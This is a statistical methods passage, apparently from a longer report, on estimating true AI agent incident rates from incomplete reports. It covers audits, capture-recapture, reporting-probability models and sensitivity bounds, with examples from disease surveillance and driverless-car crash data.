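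The range is wide because the estimate of π depends on only four reported incidents. The auditor can narrow it by using the size of the sample. At B's true rate of 1.7 incidents per thousand runs, an auditor would have to read about 23,500 runs to find 40, which is 23.5% of the total. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives an estimator for this situation, which it developed for counting cases of disease:

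N̂ = n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁ / ψ.

Here n₁₁ is the number of incidents in both the reports and the audit, n₁₀ the number only in the reports, n₀₁ the number only in the audit, and ψ the share of runs audited. For B, this gives 4 + 13 + 36/0.235 ≈ 170, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 220. The interval is much narrower because the formula scales up only the unreported incidents and doesn't divide by the uncertain π. An analyst would still need π to correct reports from runs that the auditor couldn't sample, such as last year's runs if B has deleted the logs.

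The same audit would be more precise for developer A, which reports 80% of its incidents. Only 34 of A's 170 incidents are unreported, so the audit would have less to scale up, and the margin of error would be about half as wide.

The formula assumes that an incident's chance of being in the sample doesn't depend on whether anyone reported it. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that the selection can't influence who comes forward. An auditor of AI logs should likewise draw the sample after the reporting deadline. If staff know in advance which runs the auditor will read, they may report more of the incidents in those runs, and the audit will overstate π.

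Auditors also make mistakes. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) allows for an imperfect test by using a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of incidents that the auditor recognises, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that the auditor passes. When incidents are rare, even a few false alarms matter. If an auditor recognises 90% of incidents but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, B's observed rate will be 2.5 per thousand instead of 1.7. B never reported the false alarms, so they will look like unreported incidents. The auditor would flag only about 60 runs in the sample, so a second reader could check them all with little effort.

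This correction misses incidents that leave no trace in the logs. If half of B's incidents are of this kind and nobody reports them, the true reporting probability is 5%, not 10%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited their own search in this way in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched 3,754 records in the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database for failures in the interaction between people and AI agents, and kept 695. They then read a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, and 23 of them qualified. They don't scale this figure up, but multiplying it by 2,775/280 suggests that the search missed about 228 qualifying records (roughly 150 to 330) and found about three-quarters of the total. The 228 may include duplicates, because the team removed duplicates only from the records that the search retrieved. The audit also doesn't cover incidents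 that never reached either database.

### Models with separate parts for rate and reporting

A *Poisson-logistic model* tries to estimate π without an audit. It uses one set of conditions, x, to predict incidents and another, w, to predict reporting:

log λ = α₀ + α₁x

log[π / (1 − π)] = β₀ + β₁w

expected reports = πλt.

For an AI agent, x might be whether the agent had internet access, and w might be whether a monitoring team was on duty. The outside information is the analyst's knowledge of which conditions belong in which equation.

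If the same conditions are in both equations, two very different sets of coefficients can fit the reports equally well, as the section on lost reports showed. *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data* (Papadopoulos and Santos Silva, 2012) describes this problem for any model that multiplies an exponential function by a logistic one. In theory, the analyst can solve it if they know the sign of one effect on reporting, or if one condition affects reporting but not the incident rate.

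In practice, such a condition may be too weak to help. An earlier discussion paper, Papadopoulos and Santos Silva's *Identification issues in models for underreported counts* (2008), gives an example with 1,962 German workers. The model estimated how many job offers each man received from data on only the offers he accepted. Being single could affect whether a man accepted an offer but not how many he received, so this condition should have identified the model. But the effect of being single was small, and two solutions fit almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −2039.4 and −2039.1. In one, education slightly reduced the number of offers and made men much more likely to accept them. In the other, it greatly increased the number of offers and made men much less likely to accept them. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise find one solution in which internet access causes incidents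 and another in which it makes people more likely to report them.

Even with the right conditions in each equation, the reports give little information about the average level of reporting. Stoner and colleagues supplied this information for tuberculosis in Brazil through a *prior*, a probability distribution representing what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. From these figures and their margins of error, the team derived a prior centred on about 88%. Their simulations suggested that if the true average were lower than about 82%, the model's 95% intervals would start to miss the true counts too often, so they widened the prior to cover roughly 70% to 96%.

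The model then estimated that regions where few patients started treatment within a day had about two-thirds the reporting probability of regions where nearly all did. A tree could use estimates like these, but in simulations where Stoner and colleagues put the conditions in the wrong equations, the model predicted the true counts worse than one with no conditions. They suggest leaving out a condition if there is substantial doubt about which equation it belongs in.

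That is a serious limitation for AI incidents, because many conditions, such as human approval, affect both equations. Public attention is also hard to assign to one equation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search data to distinguish real changes in risk from surges in reporting. But a serious incident can itself make people search, so a model that treats searches only as a measure of attention could attribute a real increase in incidents to increased reporting. The paper also estimates reporting delays and adjusts recent counts upwards, which helps with late reports but not with incidents that nobody reports.

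Brennan and colleagues tested Poisson-logistic models on medical data where the true totals were known. In one test, they counted injuries from violence as "reported" only if they led to a hospital stay, then tried to estimate the total, including injuries treated without a stay. They built into the model that men were more likely than women to be admitted, and they pulled its estimates of π towards 0.5. The 90% intervals for π still covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, although the estimated injury rates were better than those from a model that ignored under-reporting. A second test, on diabetes care, gave good estimates of both rate and reporting, but the team had pulled the average π towards its true value of 0.01. In both tests, they had also used the true data to choose the form of the equations. An analyst of AI incidents would not know the true average π or have the true data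 to guide that choice.

The model is more useful when combined with an audit. *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data* (Dvorzak and Wagner, 2016) combines validation data with a procedure that selects which conditions belong in each equation. Stoner and colleagues found that adding fully reported counts improved their predictions more than tightening the prior did. An audit of a few set-ups could supply such counts, and the model could then estimate π for similar, unaudited set-ups.

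### Repeated reports of the same incident

Duplicate reports can show how quickly people report a type of incident. The first report establishes that the incident exists, and Liu and colleagues use later ones to estimate the reporting rate r:

r̂ = number of later reports / total time in which later reports could arrive.

The analyst counts the reports of each incident that arrive after the first one, until someone inspects or resolves the incident or a fixed period ends. The choice of stopping time matters because if the analyst stopped just before the second report, every count would be zero, however often people reported.

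Suppose a company's AI agent sometimes posts a wrong price, and each one stays on the website for three days. Customers report 100 wrong prices. Those prices stay up for a total of 165 days after their first reports, and customers send 33 more reports in that time. The reporting rate is 33/165 = 0.2 per day. The probability of at least one report in three days is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 3) = 45%, so about 222 wrong prices must have occurred, and about 122 of them went unreported. To calculate this, the company has to know how long a wrong price stays up if nobody reports it, which it can't learn from the reports.

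Liu and colleagues mainly estimate reporting delays, which doesn't require that information. For a hazardous tree in New York, they estimated an average delay before the first report of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. They checked their model against reports after Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020, for which they knew roughly when the damage had happened. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is better at comparing groups than at estimating the delay for a single incident.

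The method requires people to report independently. Liu and colleagues say it suits public problems, such as potholes, better than private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. Many agent incidents are private. If an agent deletes one customer's files, only that customer is likely to report it, so the lack of duplicates can't be used to estimate how likely the customer was to report it. Even for New York's trees, the team estimated with its preferred model that about two-thirds of incidents could receive only one report.

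News databases contain many duplicate reports, but these are rarely independent, because journalists often follow up one another's stories. A few famous incidents also account for many of the duplicates, while obscure incidents may have no reports at all. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* counted 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025, an average of 4.4 each. If reports were independent and equally likely for every incident, that average would imply that the database missed only about 1% of incidents, which is implausibly low.

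### Overlap between databases

*Capture–recapture* methods began with wildlife. Biologists caught and marked some animals, released them, and later caught a second batch. If a third of the second batch had marks, they inferred that they had originally marked about a third of the population. With two databases that contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, m of them in both, the estimate is

N̂ = n₁n₂ / m.

Wang and colleagues counted the incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Six were in both, which makes 30 different incidents. The formula gives 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53, which would mean that 23 incidents were in neither database. This calculation is only an illustration and isn't in the study, which used the overlap to show that neither database was sufficient alone. With just six matches, random variation alone could put the total anywhere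 from about 30 to 70.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) notes that this assumption holds if one list is a random sample drawn without regard to the other. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both rely on news reports, so they over-represent large, English-speaking companies, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. An incident in one is thus more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated number of incidents too low.

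Suppose 100 incidents happen and the press covers 50. Each database independently picks up 60% of the covered incidents, so each has 30 and they share 18. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which is the number of incidents the press covered. The 50 incidents it didn't cover have no effect on the estimate.

Missed matches can instead inflate the estimate. Two databases may describe the same incident, but only one may use "agent" in the title. If three of the AIAAIC incidents were also in the AI Incident Database under other titles, the figures would be 20, 19 and 9, and the estimate would fall from 53 to 42. Wang and colleagues' wider search retrieved 979 records from the two databases, and the team found only 29 duplicates between them. With these figures, the formula would give an estimate of more than 7,000 incidents. This estimate may be so much larger partly because of missed matches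 or search terms that worked better in one database than in the other.

Matching is also difficult because databases count events differently. The OECD's monitor can split one incident into several entries, while Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database sometimes combines closely related events. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues give a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

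A tree needs an estimate for each combination of conditions, not just a total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into strata, notes which of several reporting systems recorded each one, and estimates how many in each stratum no system recorded. For AI agents, the strata could be set-ups. But six matches spread over the four set-ups in the two-developer example would leave one or two in each, and a set-up with no matches would have an infinite estimate. With the public data now available, capture–recapture is more useful for warning that databases are incomplete than for correcting a tree.

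### Learning from reported and unreported runs

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is for data in which only some positive cases have a label. Incident logs have this form because a run with a report had an incident, but a run without a report may or may not have had one. An ordinary classification tree would treat every run without a report as harmless.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) adapts decision trees to such data. Let q be the share of all runs that had an incident, which the analyst must know or estimate separately. For a group of runs g, the tree estimates the shares of all runs that are in the group and did or did not have an incident. In the simplest version, these are

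W_p = q × (reports in g / all reports)

W_n = (runs in g / all runs) − W_p.

The group's estimated incident rate is W_p / (W_p + W_n). The tree chooses the splits that most reduce the expected error calculated from these weights. In the paper's experiments, a version that prevents part of the estimated error from becoming negative worked better than the basic version.

The formula for W_p assumes that the reports are a random sample of all incidents. It therefore corrects the overall rate but not differences in reporting. In the two-developer example, q is 0.17%, and A filed 136 of the 153 reports. The method estimates 3.0 incidents per thousand runs for A and 0.4 for B. Their average is correct, but A appears eight times as dangerous as B even though both have a true rate of 1.7.

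An analyst could fit a separate tree for each developer, with its own q. This would correct both averages, but each q would have to come from an audit or a similar source. When incidents are this rare, a positive-unlabelled tree will usually find much the same groups within a developer as an ordinary rate tree. Positive-unlabelled trees are more useful when incidents are common, such as wrong answers from a chatbot. Many conversations without a report would contain a wrong answer, and treating them all as correct could badly distort an ordinary classification tree.

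### Putting the estimate into the tree

An analyst who has an estimate of π can correct a rate tree by changing the exposure. The expected number of reports is πλt, so

log(expected reports) = log λ + log t + log π.

A rate tree treats log t as an offset. Adding log π to the offset is equivalent to replacing the t runs with πt runs, the number that would have produced the same reports if every incident had been reported. In rpart, the analyst enters πt as the exposure.

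Multiplying each developer's 100,000 runs by its reporting probability, π = 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, gives 80,000 for A and 10,000 for B. A's 136 reports and B's 17 then both give 1.7 incidents per thousand runs. The gain from splitting on developer falls from 105.4 to zero, and the tree splits first on internet access, with a gain of 54.3. It then separates the open runs without approval and gives their correct rate, 8 per thousand for both developers.

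The tree treats π as exact, although the audit left it uncertain. To carry that uncertainty through, the analyst draws a value of π from the range of plausible values, refits the tree, and repeats this many times. Three possible values for B show what happens, with A's π fixed at 0.8:

| B's π | B's estimated incidents per 1,000 runs | Gain from developer | Gain from internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
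| 0.05 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 54.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 0 | 54.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 8.7 | 54.3 |

Internet access is the first split in every row. Splitting on developer would make B look twice as dangerous as A in the first row and half as dangerous in the last. The analyst can therefore trust the finding about internet access but shouldn't rank the developers. An error in B's π doesn't change the apparent effect of internet access here because both developers have the same mix of set-ups, but it would if B had mostly open runs.

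These draws account for uncertainty about π but not for random variation in the reports. To include both, the analyst can also resample the data for each draw, taking whole weeks or customers if incidents cluster within them. As in the stability check for direct searches, the analyst should record how often each set-up falls in the high-rate region.

The correction works only if the estimate of π varies with the same conditions as the true π. In an earlier example, both developers reported 10% of incidents in open runs without approval and 80% elsewhere, which spread the reports evenly and hid the dangerous set-up. An audit that estimated π only by developer would get 47% for both, and the corrected tree would still show no high-risk region. With a separate estimate for each set-up, the 16 reports from open runs without approval would be divided by 2,000 runs instead of 20,000, and the region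 would reappear with a rate of 8 per thousand.

Estimating π separately for each set-up makes each estimate less precise. Of the 40 incidents in the audit of B, about 19 would be in open runs without approval, and B would have reported about 2 of those. The 95% interval for π in that set-up would be about 1% to 33%. With an audit this large, it may be better to grow a tree on the audited runs alone, because the incident rate would be clearly higher in the 2,350 open runs without approval (19 incidents) than in the other 21,150 runs (21 incidents). Smaller audits will rarely have enough incidents for this.

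The correction can also magnify false reports. In the earlier example, false reports doubled the reported rate in B's safe set-ups to 0.2 per thousand runs. Dividing that rate by a π of 0.10 gives 2 incidents per thousand runs, twice the true rate. B's 17 reports are therefore worth checking before scaling them up.

### Where to spend audits

A company that uses a tree to choose where to audit may miss unreported incidents if it audits only the leaf with the highest reported rate, because those incidents may be in leaves that look safe. When A reported 80% of its incidents and B reported 10%, the uncorrected tree put B's most dangerous runs in the leaf that looked safest, and auditing only the top leaf would not have revealed the mistake.

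If the aim is to estimate the total number of incidents as precisely as possible, the share of runs to audit in each group should be proportional to the square root of its unreported incident rate:

ψ ∝ √(unreported incidents / runs).

For B, that rate is 7.2 per thousand in open runs without approval and 0.9 elsewhere. The best plan is therefore to audit runs from the dangerous set-up √8 ≈ 2.8 times as often as other runs, even though their rate is eight times as high. If 20,000 runs are audited, about 4,800 would come from the dangerous set-up and 15,200 from the rest. Even an auditor who knew which set-up was dangerous would take about three-quarters of the sample from the others, because they have 90% of the runs.

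The company doesn't know these rates in advance, but it can begin with a small random sample and use the results to plan a larger one. The first sample should cover every set-up within each leaf, because a leaf can combine very different set-ups. A thousand runs drawn at random from B's leaf would contain only about one or two unreported incidents, but a thousand from its open runs without approval would contain about seven.

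An audit that finds no unreported incidents in n runs still puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on their rate. Finding none in 3,000 runs would rule out a rate much above 1 per thousand, but finding none in 100 would rule out only rates above about 30 per thousand, which would not show that a leaf is safe.

A language model can reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it screens all of B's runs and flags 1,000, which contain 80% of the incidents. People then read all the flagged runs and a random 5,000 of the others. Reading these 6,000 runs would give an estimate of the total number of incidents about as precise as reading 20,000 at random. Without the unflagged sample, the company could not estimate how many incidents the model missed. But that sample would contain only one or two incidents on average, and each would count as about 20 in the estimate, so the result could vary greatly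 between samples.

Auditors also need to know when they can stop looking for new kinds of failure. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If the audit of B found five kinds of incident only once in 23,500 runs, this estimate is about 0.02%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. The paper also shows how to use automated labels for some runs without losing the guarantee. The basic version assumes that the test runs resemble those in real use, so an audit of office hours alone would be weak evidence about an agent that also works at night.

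Finally, the company should keep incidents found by auditors separate from ordinary reports. Otherwise, conditions that are audited more could appear to have more incidents in the next tree.

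## Comparisons and bounds that need no reporting probability

Estimating the reporting probability π usually takes an audit or a strong assumption. Some comparisons don't need an estimate because the same π multiplies the numerator and denominator of a ratio and cancels. If it doesn't cancel, an analyst can still calculate how uneven reporting would have to be to produce the result.

### Comparing conditions within one reporter

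In the two-developer example, A reports 80% of its incidents and B reports 10%. At both developers, the reported incident rate for open runs without approval is eight times the rate for other runs, which is also the true ratio. B's ratio is less certain because it is based on only 17 reports. Its 95% interval is about 3 to 21, compared with 6 to 11 for A.

The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines such ratios without comparing one developer with another:

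ratio = Σ (m_k t′_k / T_k) / Σ (m′_k t_k / T_k).

For developer k, m_k and t_k are the reports and runs in the region, m′_k and t′_k are those outside it, and T_k is total runs. Here the formula gives 64.8 / 8.1 = 8. It also gives the correct ratio of 1 in the earlier example where every set-up was equally safe but pooled reports made internet access look dangerous. In a tree, the analyst can get similar protection by forcing the first split to be on the reporter.

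*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that crash counts also depend on how much a system drives and under what conditions. The method therefore still needs exposure data for each side of the split.

The comparison fails if the condition changes who notices an incident, as human approval can. Developers may all miss the same incidents for this reason, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the comparison is sound.

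### Comparing trends

A trend compares a group with itself at an earlier time, so the reporting probability π cancels if it hasn't changed. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed.

Their own data on chatbots and self-harm show how easily this can fail. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each describing an individual suicide. The 12 for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three summaries of wider patterns. Entries therefore rose sixfold and individual cases threefold, but the estimated instances of harm rose at least 5,000-fold. Two of the summaries accounted for almost all of that increase.

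The reporting probability π may also change over time. Trout and colleagues suggest that public attention to AI brings more incidents into the database, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of attention. If π falls from 20% to 10% while the incident rate doubles, the reported rate stays the same.

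Comparing two trends requires a weaker assumption. If the reported rate rises by 50% in open runs and stays flat in closed ones, any change in π by the same factor in both cancels out of the comparison. Adding an approval step only to the open runs would invalidate the comparison, because the people approving actions would notice more incidents there.

### Disproportionality ratios

Drug-safety analysts often have reports of side effects but no reliable count of the people who took each drug. They can instead ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large part of a drug's reports. For AI developers, suppose the expected reports of event type e from developer d are

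t_d × λ_de × π_d × ρ_e,

where π_d depends only on the developer and ρ_e only on the type of event. The *reporting odds ratio* divides one developer's ratio of two event types by another's, so t, π and ρ all cancel.

Suppose A has 40 incidents in which an agent deletes files and 130 other incidents, while B has 80 and 90. At their usual reporting rates, A files 32 deletion reports and 104 others, and B files 8 and 9. A has four times as many deletion reports as B, but the reporting odds ratio for B is (8/9) / (32/104) = 2.9, the same as with complete data.

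The ratio doesn't show that B deletes files more often. It would also be 2.9 if B had 40 deletions, the same as A, but only 45 other incidents. The ratio is misleading, too, if something affects the reporting of one event type at one developer. If a news story makes B's customers twice as likely to report deletions, the ratio doubles to 5.8 even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Quasi-induced exposure

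Road safety researchers can estimate exposure from the crashes themselves. *Quasi-induced exposure* uses two-vehicle crashes in which one driver was at fault. It treats the other drivers as a random sample of everyone on the road, because they were hit merely for being there. Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, give the usual measure for a group i:

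involvement ratio = (D1ᵢ / ΣD1) / (D2ᵢ / ΣD2),

where D1 counts at-fault drivers and D2 the others. If young drivers are 30% of those at fault and 20% of those not at fault, their ratio is 1.5.

Each lost report removes one driver from each list, so under-reporting cancels out if the chance of losing a report doesn't depend on who was driving either car. It wouldn't cancel out if at-fault drivers in one group more often persuaded the other driver not to call the police.

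The method also requires a fair judgment of fault. Zhang, Cai and Li point to evidence that police more often give citations to some groups, such as drivers with suspended licences, even when those drivers didn't cause the crash.

The random-sample assumption can also fail. In the 114,666 Michigan crashes that Zhang, Cai and Li studied, heavy vehicles made up 12% of the not-at-fault vehicles when the other driver was speeding, but 4% when the other driver had failed to stop in time. The estimated exposure of heavy vehicles therefore differs threefold depending on which of the two groups of crashes the analyst uses.

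A standard check compares not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle and three-vehicle crashes, assuming that a third car's involvement is even more random. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* made this comparison using 90,467 two-vehicle and 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. Few incidents with AI agents involve a bystander comparable to a not-at-fault driver, so the method is mainly useful for vehicles.

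### Restricting the data to severe events

An analyst can also keep only incidents so severe that nearly all of them produce a report. If people report at least 90% of severe incidents under every condition, uneven reporting can distort a ratio by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

This gives the ratio of severe incident rates, which equals the ratio of all incident rates only if incidents are equally likely to become severe on both sides. That condition failed for the crashes studied in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Of 167 driverless-car crashes, 87 involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with empty cars and 44% of those with passengers. Overall, 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human-driven comparison crashes. Leaving out the empty cars narrows that gap by about 42%.

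Counting only injury crashes would make driverless cars seem to drive better partly because they carried fewer people. Jang notes that restricting the data to cars with passengers also has a drawback, because paid trips may differ in route, time and speed from trips to reposition a car.

### The mix of crash types

Jang mainly asked whether automated cars have a different mix of crash types from human-driven cars. Answering this requires no mileage data, so the study could include every company that files crash reports under NHTSA's order. As with disproportionality ratios, a company's overall exposure and reporting rate cancel, but differences in how fully it reports each crash type do not.

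The federal files contained 3,773 filings. Jang removed old versions and duplicates, crashes where the automation wasn't engaged, crashes off public roads, and events that weren't crashes, which left 2,450 incidents. Of these, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years that could be compared with a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model assigned each crash a type based on the company's account of it.

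Companies have to report many minor crashes that nobody would report to the police, so the two sources were not directly comparable. Jang used two definitions to select crashes that police would probably have recorded:

- The severity definition required at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. It selected 243 of the 828 incidents.
- The judgment definition asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The language model answered "yes" for 230 incidents and "maybe" for another 65.

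Jang claimed a difference only if it appeared under both definitions. The study also varied how it treated tows and "maybe" answers, and reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

Two differences remained. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

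The single-vehicle result is the stronger of the two. Where NHTSA's fields could identify these crashes, the language model found all of them but wrongly added some others. Correcting for this makes the driverless share even smaller. No field identifies turns across a path, so Jang tested that result by counting every crash in which either vehicle was recorded as turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio was still below 1 against the unweighted human data (0.57 to 0.76), but it was 1.24 against the reweighted data. The turning result therefore depends more on the language model's coding.

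Even a correctly measured difference in shares doesn't show that the rates differ. If human drivers have 20 turning crashes among 100 and automated cars have 20 among 200 over the same distance, the automated share is half as large, but their turning crashes are just as frequent. Companies may also choose routes with fewer difficult turns. But Jang cites separate studies of Waymo that used mileage and found especially large reductions in intersection crashes, which makes a real difference more likely.

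Requiring a result to hold under both definitions helps guard against choosing a convenient threshold, but both definitions use the same company filings. If companies systematically failed to file one type of crash, that type would be scarce under both.

### Who strikes whom

Jang also applied quasi-induced exposure to rear-end crashes that met the severity definition. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a human baseline of 1. Excluding the dominant operator gave a similar ratio, 0.143, but a wider interval, 0 to 0.45.

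This assumes that driverless cars are struck in proportion to how much they drive. If abrupt braking doubles the rate at which other drivers hit them, the adjusted ratio is 0.24. It would have to raise that rate more than eightfold to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely. Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). That is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car can brake hard and still be moving when another car hits it.

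The study used NHTSA's record of which parts of the vehicles made contact to decide which car struck the other. Working from the companies' written accounts instead, the language model identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle. Relying on those accounts would have made automated cars look better than they were.

### Two false leads

The most striking result in the crash data was an artefact of how severity was defined. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, the share of backing crashes was 10.3 times as high among driverless cars as among human drivers. But fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. In the full set of 2,450 incidents, tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 cases and the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes met the severity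 definition. A severity criterion has to mean the same thing in both groups, so an analyst should check whether a result holds without it.

The field for the type of driver was also misleading. Waymo enters "None" when a car has no driver, whereas Cruise entered "Remote". Selecting "None" gave 456 incidents, 455 of them from Waymo, so a tree that split on this code would compare Waymo with everyone else rather than driverless cars with supervised ones. Including cars with a remote operator gave 576 incidents, 79% of them from Waymo. Both main findings hold with either definition of driverless, but the evidence under the narrower one comes almost entirely from Waymo. Tabulating each code by reporter before growing a tree would reveal fields that merely identify a company.

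### How much uneven reporting would explain a result?

As the section on lost reports showed, the ratio of a region's reported rate to that of other runs, r, is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of reporting probabilities. For the true ratio to be 1, reporting in the region must therefore be r times as complete. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a version that also allows for false reports. If the true ratio is at least 1, it is no smaller than

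r / max(s₁/s₀, f₁/f₀),

where s is the chance that a real event produces a report and f the chance that a non-event does, with 1 for the region and 0 for everywhere else. A reported ratio of 8 could therefore vanish only if real incidents were at least eight times as likely to produce a report in the region, or if harmless runs there were at least eight times as likely to produce a false one.

A can't report more than 100% of its incidents, which limits how much uneven reporting can inflate the ratio. If A reports at least 20% of its incidents outside the region, the share it reports inside can be at most five times as large. A reported ratio of 8 would then mean a true ratio of at least 1.6, assuming there are no false reports.

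An analyst who can estimate a range for how complete reporting is in the region relative to elsewhere can calculate a range for the true ratio. If reporting in the region is between half and three times as complete as elsewhere, a reported ratio of 8 means a true ratio between 2.7 and 16. To allow for chance as well, the analyst can divide the lower end of the confidence interval by 3 and double the upper end. A's interval of 5.7 to 11.2 becomes about 1.9 to 22.

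*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* derives a similar bound for a group's rate of harm relative to the population average. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group experiences harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

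The paper also tested whether groups were over-represented in American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a threshold of twice a group's share of vaccinated people, one of its tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed the higher risk in young men. Using this threshold assumes that no group filed false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, which the reports alone can't establish.

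Uneven reporting may also combine with other biases. A company that wants to know whether missing approval *causes* incidents has to consider whether staff skip approval on riskier jobs. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele's *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) limits the combined bias by multiplying the largest distortion from each source. A confounder (an unmeasured difference between groups) can distort a ratio by at most ab / (a + b − 1), where a is its association with the condition and b its association with the outcome.

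Suppose risky jobs are twice as common in the region and have 2.5 times the incident rate. They can inflate the ratio by at most 2 × 2.5 / 3.5 = 1.43. If reporting is also up to three times as complete in the region, a reported ratio of 8 implies a causal ratio of at least 8 / (3 × 1.43) ≈ 1.9.

### Manski bounds and the E-value in AI incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose two methods for judging whether harm really rises with automation, using databases such as the AI Incident Database. *Manski bounds* give the range of answers that the missing data allow. The *E-value* measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Srivastava and Sah only sketch the proposal briefly and leave the empirical work to others.

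With no assumptions about missing incidents, Manski bounds are too wide to be useful. A's open runs without approval had 64 reports in 10,000 runs, so between 0.64% and 100% of them could have had an incident. Assuming that at most a share u of incidents is missing in every group narrows the range for the true ratio to

r(1 − u) to r / (1 − u).

A ratio of 8 then stays above 1 as long as u is below 87.5%.

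Such bounds can be useful where reporting is good. If the 91% reporting rate for wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft applied equally everywhere, even a ratio of 1.2 would stay above 1 after allowing for unreported collisions. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues' rough figures imply that the AI Incident Database captured at most 110,025 of about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, so more than 97% were missing. Uneven reporting could then explain any ratio below about 36. Private conversations are an especially hard case, but bounds this wide would rarely help an analyst choose between deployment conditions.

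For an observed risk ratio RR, the E-value is

RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)].

If RR is below 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking its inverse before calculating the E-value. A ratio of 8 has an E-value of 15.5, which means that a confounder equally associated with the condition and with incidents would need both associations to be at least 15.5 to explain the ratio fully. An eightfold difference in reporting probability would also explain it, because uneven reporting multiplies the ratio directly. The E-value is larger than the ratio whenever the ratio exceeds 1, so using it to judge under-reporting makes the result look more robust than it is.

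If uneven reporting and confounding are both present, each can be even weaker and still explain the whole ratio. Smith and colleagues describe a "multi-bias E-value" for such combinations. If uneven reporting and both of a confounder's associations have the same strength x, together they could account for a ratio of 8 when x³ / (2x − 1) = 8, which gives x ≈ 3.7.

Among the Agent Incident Registry's records of generative AI agents, the share with actual harm was 6.4 times as high for fully autonomous agents as for assistants. The type of record could explain nearly all of this difference, even though the E-value is large, at 12.3. Records of attacks and accidents were 67 times as likely to involve harm as records from researchers, and 6.6 times as common among autonomous agents as among assistants. By the formula for a confounder, these two associations could inflate a ratio by a factor of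 up to 6.1.

The E-value is still correct here, since a confounder's very strong association with harm can compensate for a weaker one with autonomy. But it is easy to misread, because in public incident data the route to publication can be associated with harm far more strongly than most medical confounders are.

Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their empirical programme needs the number of deployments behind the incidents, and that most AI incident taxonomies have no field for the level of automation. Public databases therefore lack the inputs for the proposed analysis, and better formulas would not supply them. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, derive tighter bounds, but some require the probability that a case enters the data, which an analyst of incident reports usually doesn't know. A company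 with complete run counts is in a much better position and can use VanderWeele and Li's simpler bound.

### Marking the leaves of a tree

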